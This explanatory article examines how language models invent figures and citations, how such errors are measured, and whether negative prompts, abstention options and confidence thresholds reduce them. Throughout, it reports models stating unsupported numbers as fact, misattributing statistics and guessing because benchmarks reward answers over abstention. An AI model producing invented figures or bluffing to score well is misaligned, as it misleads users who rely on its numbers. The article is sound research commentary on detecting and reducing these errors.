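# Negative prompts and few-shot examples as ways to reduce invented figures in language-model answers

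## What an invented figure is, and why language models produce them

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often include percentages, sums of money, dates and counts in their answers. Some of these numbers come from a document the user supplied, or from facts repeated many times in the training text. Others have no traceable source. Two easy remedies change only the wording of the request: telling the model not to speculate, and showing it a few examples of the kind of answer wanted.

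In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026), Sam Illingworth describes an invented figure in a summary by Claude, Anthropic's model. In April 2026 Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper that Illingworth had written with Kirsten Jack, and the summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is a qualitative study of poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analyses what the participants' poems showed about their view of environmental change. It does not discuss memory or contain the figure 27%. The summary also misdated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018. Illingworth writes that such a figure is "the kind of detail that makes a sentence feel checked". A reader who had not written the paper could not have caught the error from the summary alone.

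This is one person's report of one answer, and Illingworth adds that newer models do much better in everyday use. The 27% is a *quantitative claim*, a statement whose truth depends on a number, such as a percentage, sum, date, count or measurement. It is also an *invented figure*, a quantitative claim with no basis in the source material or in any real source, even if it happens to be right.

The wider term is *hallucination*, which here means content that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material supplied with the request. Pesaranghader and Li (2026) use the word about as broadly in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it only for plausible falsehoods, so a guess that happened to be true would not count.

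### A briefing with good and bad numbers

Suppose a manager gives a model a short note and asks for a briefing. According to the note, a customer-support pilot ran for 6 weeks, handled 1,240 tickets and cut the median response time from 50 minutes to 40. The note has no cost data. It is the *source material*, the text or data in the prompt that the model is meant to draw on. The model's briefing contains three claims: support got 20% faster, the pilot saved $180,000, and "studies show 35% savings".

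The first claim is sound even though the number 20 doesn't appear in the note, because ten minutes is 20% of fifty. ("Response time fell by 20%" would be clearer, since "faster" could also refer to speed, which rose by 25%.) The $180,000 figure cannot be derived from the note's numbers. Neither can the figure in the third claim, which also carries a false attribution that may well make a reader less inclined to check it. The table adds two more errors that such a briefing could contain.

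| Claim | What the note supports | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "20% faster" | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | Legitimate calculation |
| "About 270 tickets a week" | 1,240 ÷ 6 is about 207 | Faulty arithmetic |
| "The 8-week pilot" | 6 weeks | Contradiction of the source |
| "Saved $180,000" | Nothing on costs | Unsupported addition (invented figure) |
| "Studies show 35% savings" | Nothing on costs, and no studies | Invented figure with wrong attribution |

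Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the input and *extrinsic* if it conflicts with the training data or the outside world. Cossio also separates faithfulness, which is adherence to the input, from factuality, which is correctness. For example, if the finance department later arrives at exactly $180,000, the model's claim will be factual but still unfaithful to the note.

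Faulty arithmetic is hard to classify in these schemes. The 270 is false, so it counts as a hallucination in the broad sense, but the model did not make it up from nothing. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) count a fault in program code as an ordinary error if a perfect debugger could repair it without changing what the code is grounded in. The same test works for figures. A perfect accountant with only the note could correct 270 to 207 but would have to delete the $180,000.

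The *hallucination rate* is the share of claims that are hallucinated, though some studies count answers instead of claims. *Claim density* is the number of quantitative claims per thousand words. Both measures are needed because a briefing with no numbers has no invented ones, but it would be useless to a manager who wanted to know about response times.

### How a model writes a number

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Pesaranghader and Li illustrate this with a sentence about whether the Bank of Canada will raise, cut or hold interest rates, where "raise" has a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. If the software samples in those proportions, the model will write that the bank is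 expected to hold rates in about one run in ten. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often.

A language model generates numbers the same way it generates words, one token at a time. After "the pilot saved $", the likely next tokens are digits, because sentences that begin that way nearly always continue with an amount. The model can therefore produce an amount that no one ever measured. A model with access to a calculator or search engine can get a number from outside, but it still generates the sentence around that number token by token.

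When a model has little basis for a figure, the figure may change from one run to the next. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. *Consistency across runs* is how far repeated answers to the same prompt agree. A *regeneration test* runs the prompt several times and treats the figures that change as suspect. A figure that recurs can still be wrong. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

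All these probabilities depend on the text of the prompt. Adding a sentence to it changes the probabilities for everything that follows, but doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed during training. The effect can be very large. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. The model left 63.2% unanswered when given the plain question, and 1.5% when the prompt added that only correct answers would earn credit, which made guessing worthwhile. Correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, or nearly ten additional wrong answers for each additional correct one.

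That instruction encouraged guessing, which the remedies discussed here discourage. A *negative prompt* states what the model must not do, such as "do not speculate" or "do not invent numbers". If it forbids a kind of claim outright, it is a *prohibition*. A *flagging instruction* is milder and allows a doubtful claim if the model marks it as doubtful. A *few-shot prompt* contains a few worked examples of input and wanted output, and a *zero-shot* prompt has none. For the customer-support briefing, a worked example might pair a similar note with a briefing whose cost line reads "not reported". That line is an *abstention*, meaning the model declines to give an answer or a figure.

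### Why models guess

Language models tend to write a number such as "$180,000" even though "not reported" is no harder to write. Kalai and colleagues explain this tendency in two stages. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

Their argument compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and the task of telling which is which. Any language model can do this sorting after a fashion: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Let *m* be the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Then the rate at which the model writes errors, *err*, satisfies

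err ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| the number of plausible erroneous ones, and δ a measure of how badly the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For figures |V|/|E| is small too: a birthday has 364 wrong dates for one right one, and a sum of money has far more wrong values than that. So where a model cannot tell true statements from false ones, it must also write false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

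A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn. For such facts, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The savings from one company's six-week pilot are a more extreme case because they never appear in the training text, so the only good answer is to abstain.

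Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but it often fails to. One explanation is that developers compare models on benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Students bluff on exams marked this way, and Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" where an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn".

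If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three, only above 75%. A user can also state such a threshold in the prompt. Few benchmarks use anything like this scoring. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in the 2026 paper, only one gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty.

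The SimpleQA results show the effect on rankings. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy alone, but if each error loses a point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. The same paper reports a simple regeneration test on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the method.

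This account of what the scores reward is hard to fault, but it is less certain that the scores caused the models to guess. Neither paper tests this by training a model under two different marking schemes, so the causal claim rests on the reasonable assumption that selecting models for high scores produces the behaviour the scores reward.

Sources also disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated, which affects how much a prompt could achieve. Cossio relays a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs, and concludes that prompting cannot remove the problem entirely. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. The two claims define hallucination differently. The proof assumes one correct output for each input and counts any other output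 as a hallucination, including "I don't know" in reply to a question that has an answer. OpenAI's definition is the relevant one for someone who wants a briefing without made-up savings figures.

### How often current models answer when they should abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, that measures this directly. It deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. The questions test recall of facts in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" differs from the one defined above. It is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly, instead of declining to answer, out of all those it failed to get right.

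Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% of all questions right, the highest accuracy the firm had measured until then. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%. For every hundred questions, it gave about 67 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and declined most of the rest. Roughly a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, which is as correct a figure as 72.6% but sounds less alarming.

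Models differ widely on this measure. In the same month, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92% and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, at 51%. Astra's accuracy was four points higher, so a model can guess less without getting fewer answers right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses a revised question set from October, lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. A prompt that tells a model not to guess therefore has far less to correct in Gemini 4 Argon than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

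These questions cover facts of every kind and are answered from memory, so they don't measure how often a model adds a savings figure to a note that has none. The experiment by Dasu and colleagues is closer in form, though it concerns code. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil, many of them for software packages that do not exist. The models made something up in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. Two-thirds of the inventions carried no caveat. How ordinary the request looked mattered a good deal. The models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but accepted a correctly spelled fictional one 94% of the time. Phrasing a task as routine work rather than a question raised the rate of invention by 21 percentage points. The study did not test figures, but if they behave like package names, asking a model to "write a short briefing with the savings"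 risks getting an invented figure.

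## How invented figures are counted

A report that some prompt produced "fewer hallucinations" can mean that a smaller share of the figures was invented, that the model stated fewer figures per thousand words, or simply that it wrote less. All three reduce the number of invented figures in front of the reader, and they multiply together:

invented figures per document = hallucination rate × claim density × length in thousands of words

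The rate here covers only quantitative claims. A 1,500-word document with 20 figures per thousand words has 30 figures, so at a rate of 10%, three are invented. The number of invented figures can fall while the rate rises if the total number of figures falls enough. The table shows a hypothetical case in which a manager replaces a plain prompt with a strict one.

| | Plain prompt | Strict prompt |
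|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,000 words | 800 words |
| Claim density | 30 per thousand words | 10 per thousand words |
| Figures stated | 30 | 8 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 75% |
| Invented figures | 15 | 6 |
| Sound figures | 15 | 2 |

The strict prompt removes nine invented figures, so someone who counts errors will prefer it. But it also removes 13 of the 15 sound figures, so a reader who quotes one of the remaining figures is more likely to pick an invented one. Lovro Lucic, who publishes tests of language models on the website Clarethium, saw a similar pattern in March 2026. Clarethium's *Most AI Numbers Are Fabricated* (2026) reports that the strictest of three prompts cut claim density to about a third of the middle one's, while the share of suspect figures rose.

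The same arithmetic applies to citations. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Meta's Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, and two bibliographic databases had no record of 48.9% of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0 per answer, and 15.8% were missing from the databases. That makes about 5.3 untraceable citations per answer for Llama and 0.5 for Claude. This gap is elevenfold, although the rates differ only threefold, because Llama also gives more than three times as many citations.

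### Figures a model leaves out

A document with no figures has zero invented figures, but its rate of invented figures is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. How an analyst treats such documents can change the result considerably. In one of Lucic's comparisons, Google's Gemini Flash wrote about three topics from a minimal prompt and used no figures for one of them. The average rate is 56% if that topic counts as 0%, and about 84% if it is left out.

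So a test also has to count abstentions and separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones. In a briefing based on the customer-support note, "not reported" is the right entry for savings but the wrong one for response time, which is in the note. Abstentions are easy to score on a question set such as AA-Omniscience, where every question calls for one answer. A briefing has no fixed list of items, but a tester can write one beforehand (length of the pilot, tickets handled, response times, savings) and record for each item whether the model gave a sound figure, a bad one or none.

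### Matching figures with the source material

Deciding whether a figure is invented is harder than the formula makes it look. Testers mainly match figures against the source material, look up the cited publication, run the prompt again, or ask a second model to judge.

Matching takes the least computation because it needs no model. Clarethium's *Method* describes a program that extracts every percentage, dollar amount, decimal and whole number from an answer and looks for exactly the same string in the source material. The program gives the same result every time.

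The program's obvious weakness is that it can flag correctly calculated figures as well as invented ones. In the customer-support briefing, it would flag both the valid 20% and the invented $180,000. In *How to Stop AI from Making Up Numbers*, Lucic expects most flags to be legitimate arithmetic but gives no count. If that is right, the share of unmatched figures is well above the share of invented ones.

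Matching can also be too lenient. A claim that "40 agents took part" would pass because the note contains the number 40, even though the 40 there refers to minutes. Lucic's program also ignores years from 2019 to 2030, so it would have missed the misdating of Illingworth's paper to 2019.

### Looking up the cited publication

A person who opens the cited report can check whether it makes the claim as well as whether it contains the number. Lucic did this for 23 claims that a model had attributed to McKinsey, BCG, Gallup, Gartner or the Standish Group. Two claims were correct, both very widely quoted: Gartner's $15 million for the cost of poor data quality and the Standish Group's 29% for the success rate of projects. The other 21 were wrong in five different ways.

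| What went wrong | What the model wrote | What Lucic found |
|---|---|---|
| Real number, different claim | McKinsey: 45% of firms had disruptions of over a month | The 45% concerns profit lost over a decade |
| Calculation presented as a finding | Gallup reports 15% higher burnout | Gallup gives stress levels of 45% and 39%, a relative difference of 15% |
| Plausible parts combined | BCG analysed 1,500 firms | BCG studied 150 |
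| Real number, wrong source | McKinsey: 85% of analytics projects fail | The figure is Gartner's |
| Changed scope | A Standish Group figure about migration projects | The figure covers all IT projects |

Not all of these figures are strictly invented. The 85% is a real statistic with the wrong name on it, and the arithmetic behind the Gallup figure is correct, so rewording the sentence could fix it. The 1,500 firms come closest to pure invention. The parts of each error are plausible, so a reader who checks only that McKinsey exists, or that 45% appears in one of its reports, will miss the error.

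The result of 2 in 23 is striking, but it is a weak estimate. The claims came from one model and eight topics. Clarethium's *Receipts*, a guide to the published data, states that the data for this check were not published, so outsiders can't see how Lucic chose or judged the claims. Even if the 23 were a random sample, the true share of correct claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

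In automated look-ups, a failed search looks like a missing publication. Allaf and Ozcan found that 78 of their 500 answers counted as hallucinated only because a request to a database had failed. When those were no longer counted as hallucinated, the share of answers with a hallucination dropped from 89.8% to 74.2%. The verdict was more reliable when a search ran and found nothing. Allaf and Ozcan checked 143 digital identifiers from answers with no verified citation, and none existed.

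A figure without a traceable source may still be right. In the same audit, a program flagged 53 answers for unsupported numbers, and the two authors, both orthodontists, rated each one. They found a wrong value in nine, judged the values in 36 acceptable but unsourced, and could not settle the other eight. The nine matter to a reader who needs to know whether a number is safe to use, and the 36 also matter to one who has to defend it in a meeting.

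### Running the prompt again

The regeneration test needs neither source material nor a citation. Its forerunner, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), used GPT-3 to write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia biographies, then generated 20 more versions of each at a high temperature, on the theory that facts the model has learned will recur while inventions will differ. In one variant, a model is used to check whether each of the 20 versions supports a given sentence. If 4 do and 16 don't, the sentence scores 0.8 on a scale where 1 means hallucinated.

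Human readers had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly wrong. SelfCheckGPT picked out the wrong ones considerably better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but researchers still use SelfCheckGPT for comparison, for example in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026). SelfCheckGPT scores whole sentences, which is a drawback for checking figures because a sentence may contain several numbers. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) describes a successor that compares single facts.

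Lucic's version uses no judging model and compares only the numbers. According to Clarethium's *Method*, each model wrote about each topic three times from the same prompt, without source material. A figure counted as stable if it appeared in all three texts and as unstable otherwise. The topics were ordinary professional ones such as hiring, clinical trial design and data governance.

| Model | Topics | Unstable percentages | Unstable figures of all kinds |
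|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 76.8% | 85.8% |

The headline of Lucic's post is that 77 to 100% of figures changed between runs. Clarethium's *Analysis* of the data shows that this range covers percentages only. The range is 86 to 95% when sums of money and counts are included.

Those numbers are very high, but the scoring rule inflates them. Suppose the three versions contain 20% and 35%, 20% and 40%, and 20% and 60%. Half the percentages in each version stay the same, but pooling the versions gives four different percentages, three of them unstable, for a score of 75%. The rule also counts a figure as unstable if just one version leaves it out. This probably happened often, since the versions from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite didn't share a single section heading and so may have covered different points.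 The documents averaged only about three figures each, and the calculation excluded topics without any.

Lucic used a temperature of 0 for most runs and reasoned that a model will then retrieve a known fact in nearly the same way each time, while a guess will vary. A guess should also repeat at temperature 0, but in practice it may not, because, as Allaf and Ozcan point out, providers don't guarantee identical output even at that setting. A tiny difference can change which of two about equally likely numbers the model picks, which fits Lucic's reasoning. But it can also change a word in the first paragraph, and with it the rest of the document.

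In other cases the rule is too generous because it compares only the numbers, not what they refer to. Grok's "70%" appeared in all three versions of a document and counted as stable, although it described revenue concentration in one, stall rates in another and staff allocation in the third.

Lucic acknowledges that an unstable figure is not necessarily false, and writes that about 46% of the unstable figures happened to match real sources. In the data files, however, Clarethium's *Analysis* of a later set of experiments gives 45.9% as the share of *all* numbers, stable or not, that matched a sheet of real statistics on the topic which the model had not seen. The share ranged from 26% to 65% across three topics. A match means only that the same number occurs somewhere on the sheet, so some matches must be luck. The matches don't show that 46% of the figures were correct, or that the other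 54% were false.

In the same experiments, when the prompt included the sheet, about 91% of the numbers matched it, yet some 38% of the distinct numbers appeared in only one of three versions. Many of these were probably real statistics that the model left out of the other versions. In a separate comparison with SelfCheckGPT on three topics, Lucic found 7% of figures unstable with source material and 72% without it, and SelfCheckGPT's scores likewise rose from 0.08 to 0.69. This is reassuring about the program, but both methods measure agreement between runs, so they would miss the same kinds of error.

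One experimenter, Lucic, did all of this work, and nobody else has replicated it. The models were small, fast versions, and their makers have since released newer ones. Lucic has, however, published the scoring code and the full text of 70 documents from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is more than many company reports offer. Lucic has also publicly corrected an earlier result. Clarethium's *Receipts* for that correction report that the effect of asking for specific answers fell from 2.34 standard deviations to 1.37 in a rerun that used instructions of equal length and separated density from raw counts. The first estimate had mixed several effects together, which the formula at the start of this section is meant to prevent.

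The tests give good reason to distrust a percentage that one of these models writes from memory. They do not give a hallucination rate.

### Asking a second model

Rerunning a prompt can't expose an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in answers to trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. In the Qwen and Llama models they tested, other errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If invented figures follow the same pattern, the regeneration test will miss a growing share of them as models get larger.

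The detection score was the chance of ranking a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. A detector based on agreement between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

A different model is less likely to make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Adding signals from a second model improved detection for every model in the study. For example, it raised the score of a Qwen2.5-7B detector trained on the trivia questions from 0.75 to 0.82 on self-consistent errors in science questions. This is encouraging for using a second model as a judge, but the method uses a specially trained classifier to read the second model's internal states. Pasting a briefing into another chatbot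 and asking "is this right?" is a much cruder check.

Unlike string matching, such a judge can use the customer-support note to confirm the 20% and detect that the note's 40 refers to minutes rather than agents. Without the note, it can rely only on its own memory.

Judges may also favor precise-looking text. In Lucic's tests, other models rated documents from the more demanding prompts as better 75% of the time, but a human expert agreed with them in none of five cases. Five cases is a very small sample, and the ratings were of overall quality rather than particular figures. Still, treating precision as a sign of quality would be a serious flaw in a judge of invented figures, because the judge could favor an invented "$180,000" over "not reported".

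### How much harm a figure does

A hallucination rate gives every error the same weight. Allaf and Ozcan object to this because a made-up citation and a made-up treatment have very different consequences for a patient. They planted something fictitious, such as a brand of braces, in 45 of their 100 questions, and sorted the models' errors by what a clinician who believed them might do. Of the 500 answers, 449 contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13%) contained one that could change a patient's treatment.

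The choice of measure also changed the comparison between models. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, and most of that gap came from citations. The share with errors that could affect treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no difference between any two models was reliable.

Two briefings with the same hallucination rate can do different amounts of harm. If each contains ten figures, two of them invented, both have a rate of 20%. In the first, the invented figures might be the number of people at a meeting and the date of a newsletter. In the second, they might be the savings and the payback period, which the company will use to decide whether to extend the pilot. If a tester gives each invented minor detail a weight of 1 and each invented figure that drives a decision a weight of 10, the first briefing scores 2 and the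 second 20.

But someone has to choose the weights. Allaf and Ozcan avoid this by reporting each level of severity separately, though they still had to decide which errors belong at each level, and no clinician outside the team rated the answers. The overall rate was 2.1 to 7.9 times the rate of serious errors, depending on which of six boundaries between levels they used. They also warn against dismissing the milder errors, because readers can't use a made-up citation to check the advice it supports.

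## What a negative prompt is and how it acts on the model

A manager can ask a model in several ways to keep invented savings out of the customer-support briefing. These requests allow different answers, though people tend to treat them all as telling the model not to make things up. The table shows five of them, each with the savings line a model would write if it followed the request literally.

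| Instruction | Wording for the briefing | Savings line if the model obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | "Do not state any figure that the note does not support." | None, or one without a figure |
| Flagging | "Mark any figure that the note does not support as unverified." | "Saved $180,000 (unverified)" |
| Permission to abstain | "If the note gives no figure, you may write 'not reported'." | "Savings: not reported", or still a guess |
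| Positive restriction | "Use only figures in the note." | None, or one without a figure |
| Confidence threshold | "Give a figure only if you are more than 75% confident that it is right. Otherwise write 'not reported'." | "Savings: not reported", if the model's confidence is low |

Only the prohibition explicitly tells the model what not to do. The positive restriction means nearly the same thing but contains no "not", so comparing the two is a fair test of whether negative wording itself matters. Flagging leaves the invented figure in the document. A marked guess isn't strictly a hallucination, because the model no longer states it as fact, but someone can easily lose the mark when copying the number into a slide.

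A prohibition rules out the $180,000 but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Permission to abstain does, so the two work well together, as in "Do not invent figures. If the note has none, write 'not reported'."

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts that programmers have built into software, found that 7% of all instructions were negative. Nearly nine in ten of these set a constraint or restriction, and programmers use negative instructions partly to reduce hallucination.

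The term "negative prompt" also has an unrelated meaning in image generation. Programs such as Stable Diffusion have a separate text box for things to keep out of the picture, such as "blur" or "extra fingers". At each step the program works out how the image would develop under the wanted and unwanted descriptions, then steers toward the first and away from the second. An ordinary chat assistant has no second input. The words "do not mention savings" go into the same text as everything else, and no separate step steers the answer away from savings. The model has to have learned in training what "do not" means.

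The 2024 method *NegativePrompt* is another source of confusion. Wang, Li and colleagues added ten discouraging remarks, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set," to ordinary prompts. They report average gains of about 13% and 46% on two sets of tasks, counting only the best of the ten remarks for each task. On one of the sets, the remarks on average lowered the score from 56.1 to 54.4 when the prompt had no worked examples, and raised it from 59.5 to 64.2 when it had five. None of the remarks is an instruction to leave something out, so these results don't show whether prohibitions work.

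### The arithmetic of a confidence threshold

The threshold instruction comes with a scoring rule that makes it precise. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding to each question the words "Answer only if you are > *t* confident", and then stating the points: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. They chose this penalty so that answering pays only above the threshold. Put into the earlier formula for the average score of a guess, where *p* is the chance of being right, this penalty yields

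*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Writing both terms over the denominator 1 − *t* gives

[*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*] / (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

because the two *pt* terms cancel. The denominator is positive for any threshold below 100%, so an answer beats the zero points for abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

At a threshold of 75%, a model that is 99% sure response time fell by 20% can expect to score (0.99 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.96 points for stating it. If the model gives the $180,000 figure a 1% chance of being right, it can expect to lose 2.96 points for stating that figure. Raising the threshold to 90% raises the penalty for a wrong answer from 3 points to 9, and lowering it to zero removes the penalty, so the scoring rewards guessing as an ordinary exam does.

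In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent rule in which abstaining earns *t* points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then earns *p* points on average, which is more than abstaining earns when *p* is greater than *t*.

The derivation shows what a model should do if it maximizes its expected score and accurately estimates its chance of being right. Small models behaved differently in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, on 500 short factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell from about 24% to 19%.

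Other wording changes had a much larger effect. The figures below are for a threshold of 75%, except where the prompt stated no threshold.

| Prompt | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| Threshold rule alone | 20% |
| The same rule stated as point penalties | 24% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule, plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

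With the "I abstain" line in place, the threshold still hardly mattered. The models abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 50% and on 92% at 90%. Those rates left little room for an increase, but four other open models that abstained only 38% to 66% of the time in this format barely reacted either. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, and their choices still barely followed the threshold. For these models, naming an acceptable way to decline affected abstention far more than the percentage did.

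Frontier models respond better. In the 2026 experiments by Kalai and colleagues that Moon took as a starting point, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that never answers. Developers could train models to do this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the same penalty as a training reward, but it also describes how hard it has been to get one model to follow whatever threshold the user picks.

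### Does forbidding something make it more likely?

A common warning about negative prompts is that they can backfire. The warning draws on a finding from psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. A prompt that says "do not mention Paris" likewise puts the word "Paris" in the model's input, which may make the model more likely to write it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. For each prompt, Rana measured *P*₀, the probability that the model's answer starts with that word when nothing forbids it. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all.

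The stronger the model's original pull toward the word, the more often it broke the rule. Where *P*₀ was below 0.2, the forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers, and where *P*₀ was 0.8 or more, it appeared in 44%. Rana fitted a logistic curve to the results:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 *P*₀))

For a weak pull of *P*₀ = 0.1, the exponent is 2.95 − 0.276 = 2.674. e^2.674 is about 14.5, so the probability is 1/15.5, or about 6%. For a strong pull of *P*₀ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.466 and e^0.466 is about 1.59, so the probability is 1/2.59, or about 39%. The curve describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

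The prohibition helped a great deal despite its 44% failure rate, because without it the model would have used the word at least 80% of the time on those prompts. Judging by Rana's averages, it cut the word's probability by about 56 percentage points in this group. In the weak-pull group it made almost no difference on average, but it backfired in a few cases. For 62 of the 1,004 weak-pull prompts, the model's top answer contained the forbidden word, and on those prompts the prohibition had raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points.

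To see why the instruction fails, Rana looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. The first version of Rana's paper lacked this comparison and had several technical errors. Rana has since rerun all the experiments, so accounts that rely on the first version are out of date.

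A better sign of failure is whether the instruction raised the word's probability. It did so in 27% of failures and 13% of successes, so naming the word is a risk, but this can't account for most failures. In another 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than ten percentage points, but the model still produced the word. In the remaining third, the instruction changed the probability little.

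Rana also traced the effect to the last few of the model's 28 successive layers, where one set of components pushes toward the forbidden word, which is the natural answer, and attention pushes against it. In failures, the push toward the word was stronger and the resistance weaker. Rana then replaced the model's internal state at single layers with the state from a run without the prohibition. In prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing the state at the final layer raised the word's probability by 38 points, while replacing it at any one of the first 18 layers had practically no effect. Most failures therefore seem to happen because the suppression in the last layers is too weak.

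Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report more widespread backfiring. They wrote 5,000 prompts that name a topic, say not to mention a particular word, and continue with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the nine open models they tested, the forbidden word was unusually probable soon after the prohibition, especially if the text that followed the prohibition was about the same topic. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little of this effect, or even the reverse.

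I don't think this result supports the usual warning very strongly, and the reason is the baseline.

Mann and colleagues compare the word's probability shortly after the prohibition with its probability after the longest stretches of filler. A word that has just appeared in a text is usually more likely to appear again, whatever words came before it, so "do mention the bear" might have produced much the same curve. Their control prompts drop the whole instruction, and apparently the word with it, so they can't rule this out. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2 Small, were also never trained to follow instructions.

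A cleaner way to test negative wording is to hold the requirement fixed and change only how it is worded. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with word counts, which a program can check. The table gives results for 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with target lengths *N* between 5 and 12 words.

| Wording | Answers of exactly *N* words |
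|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |

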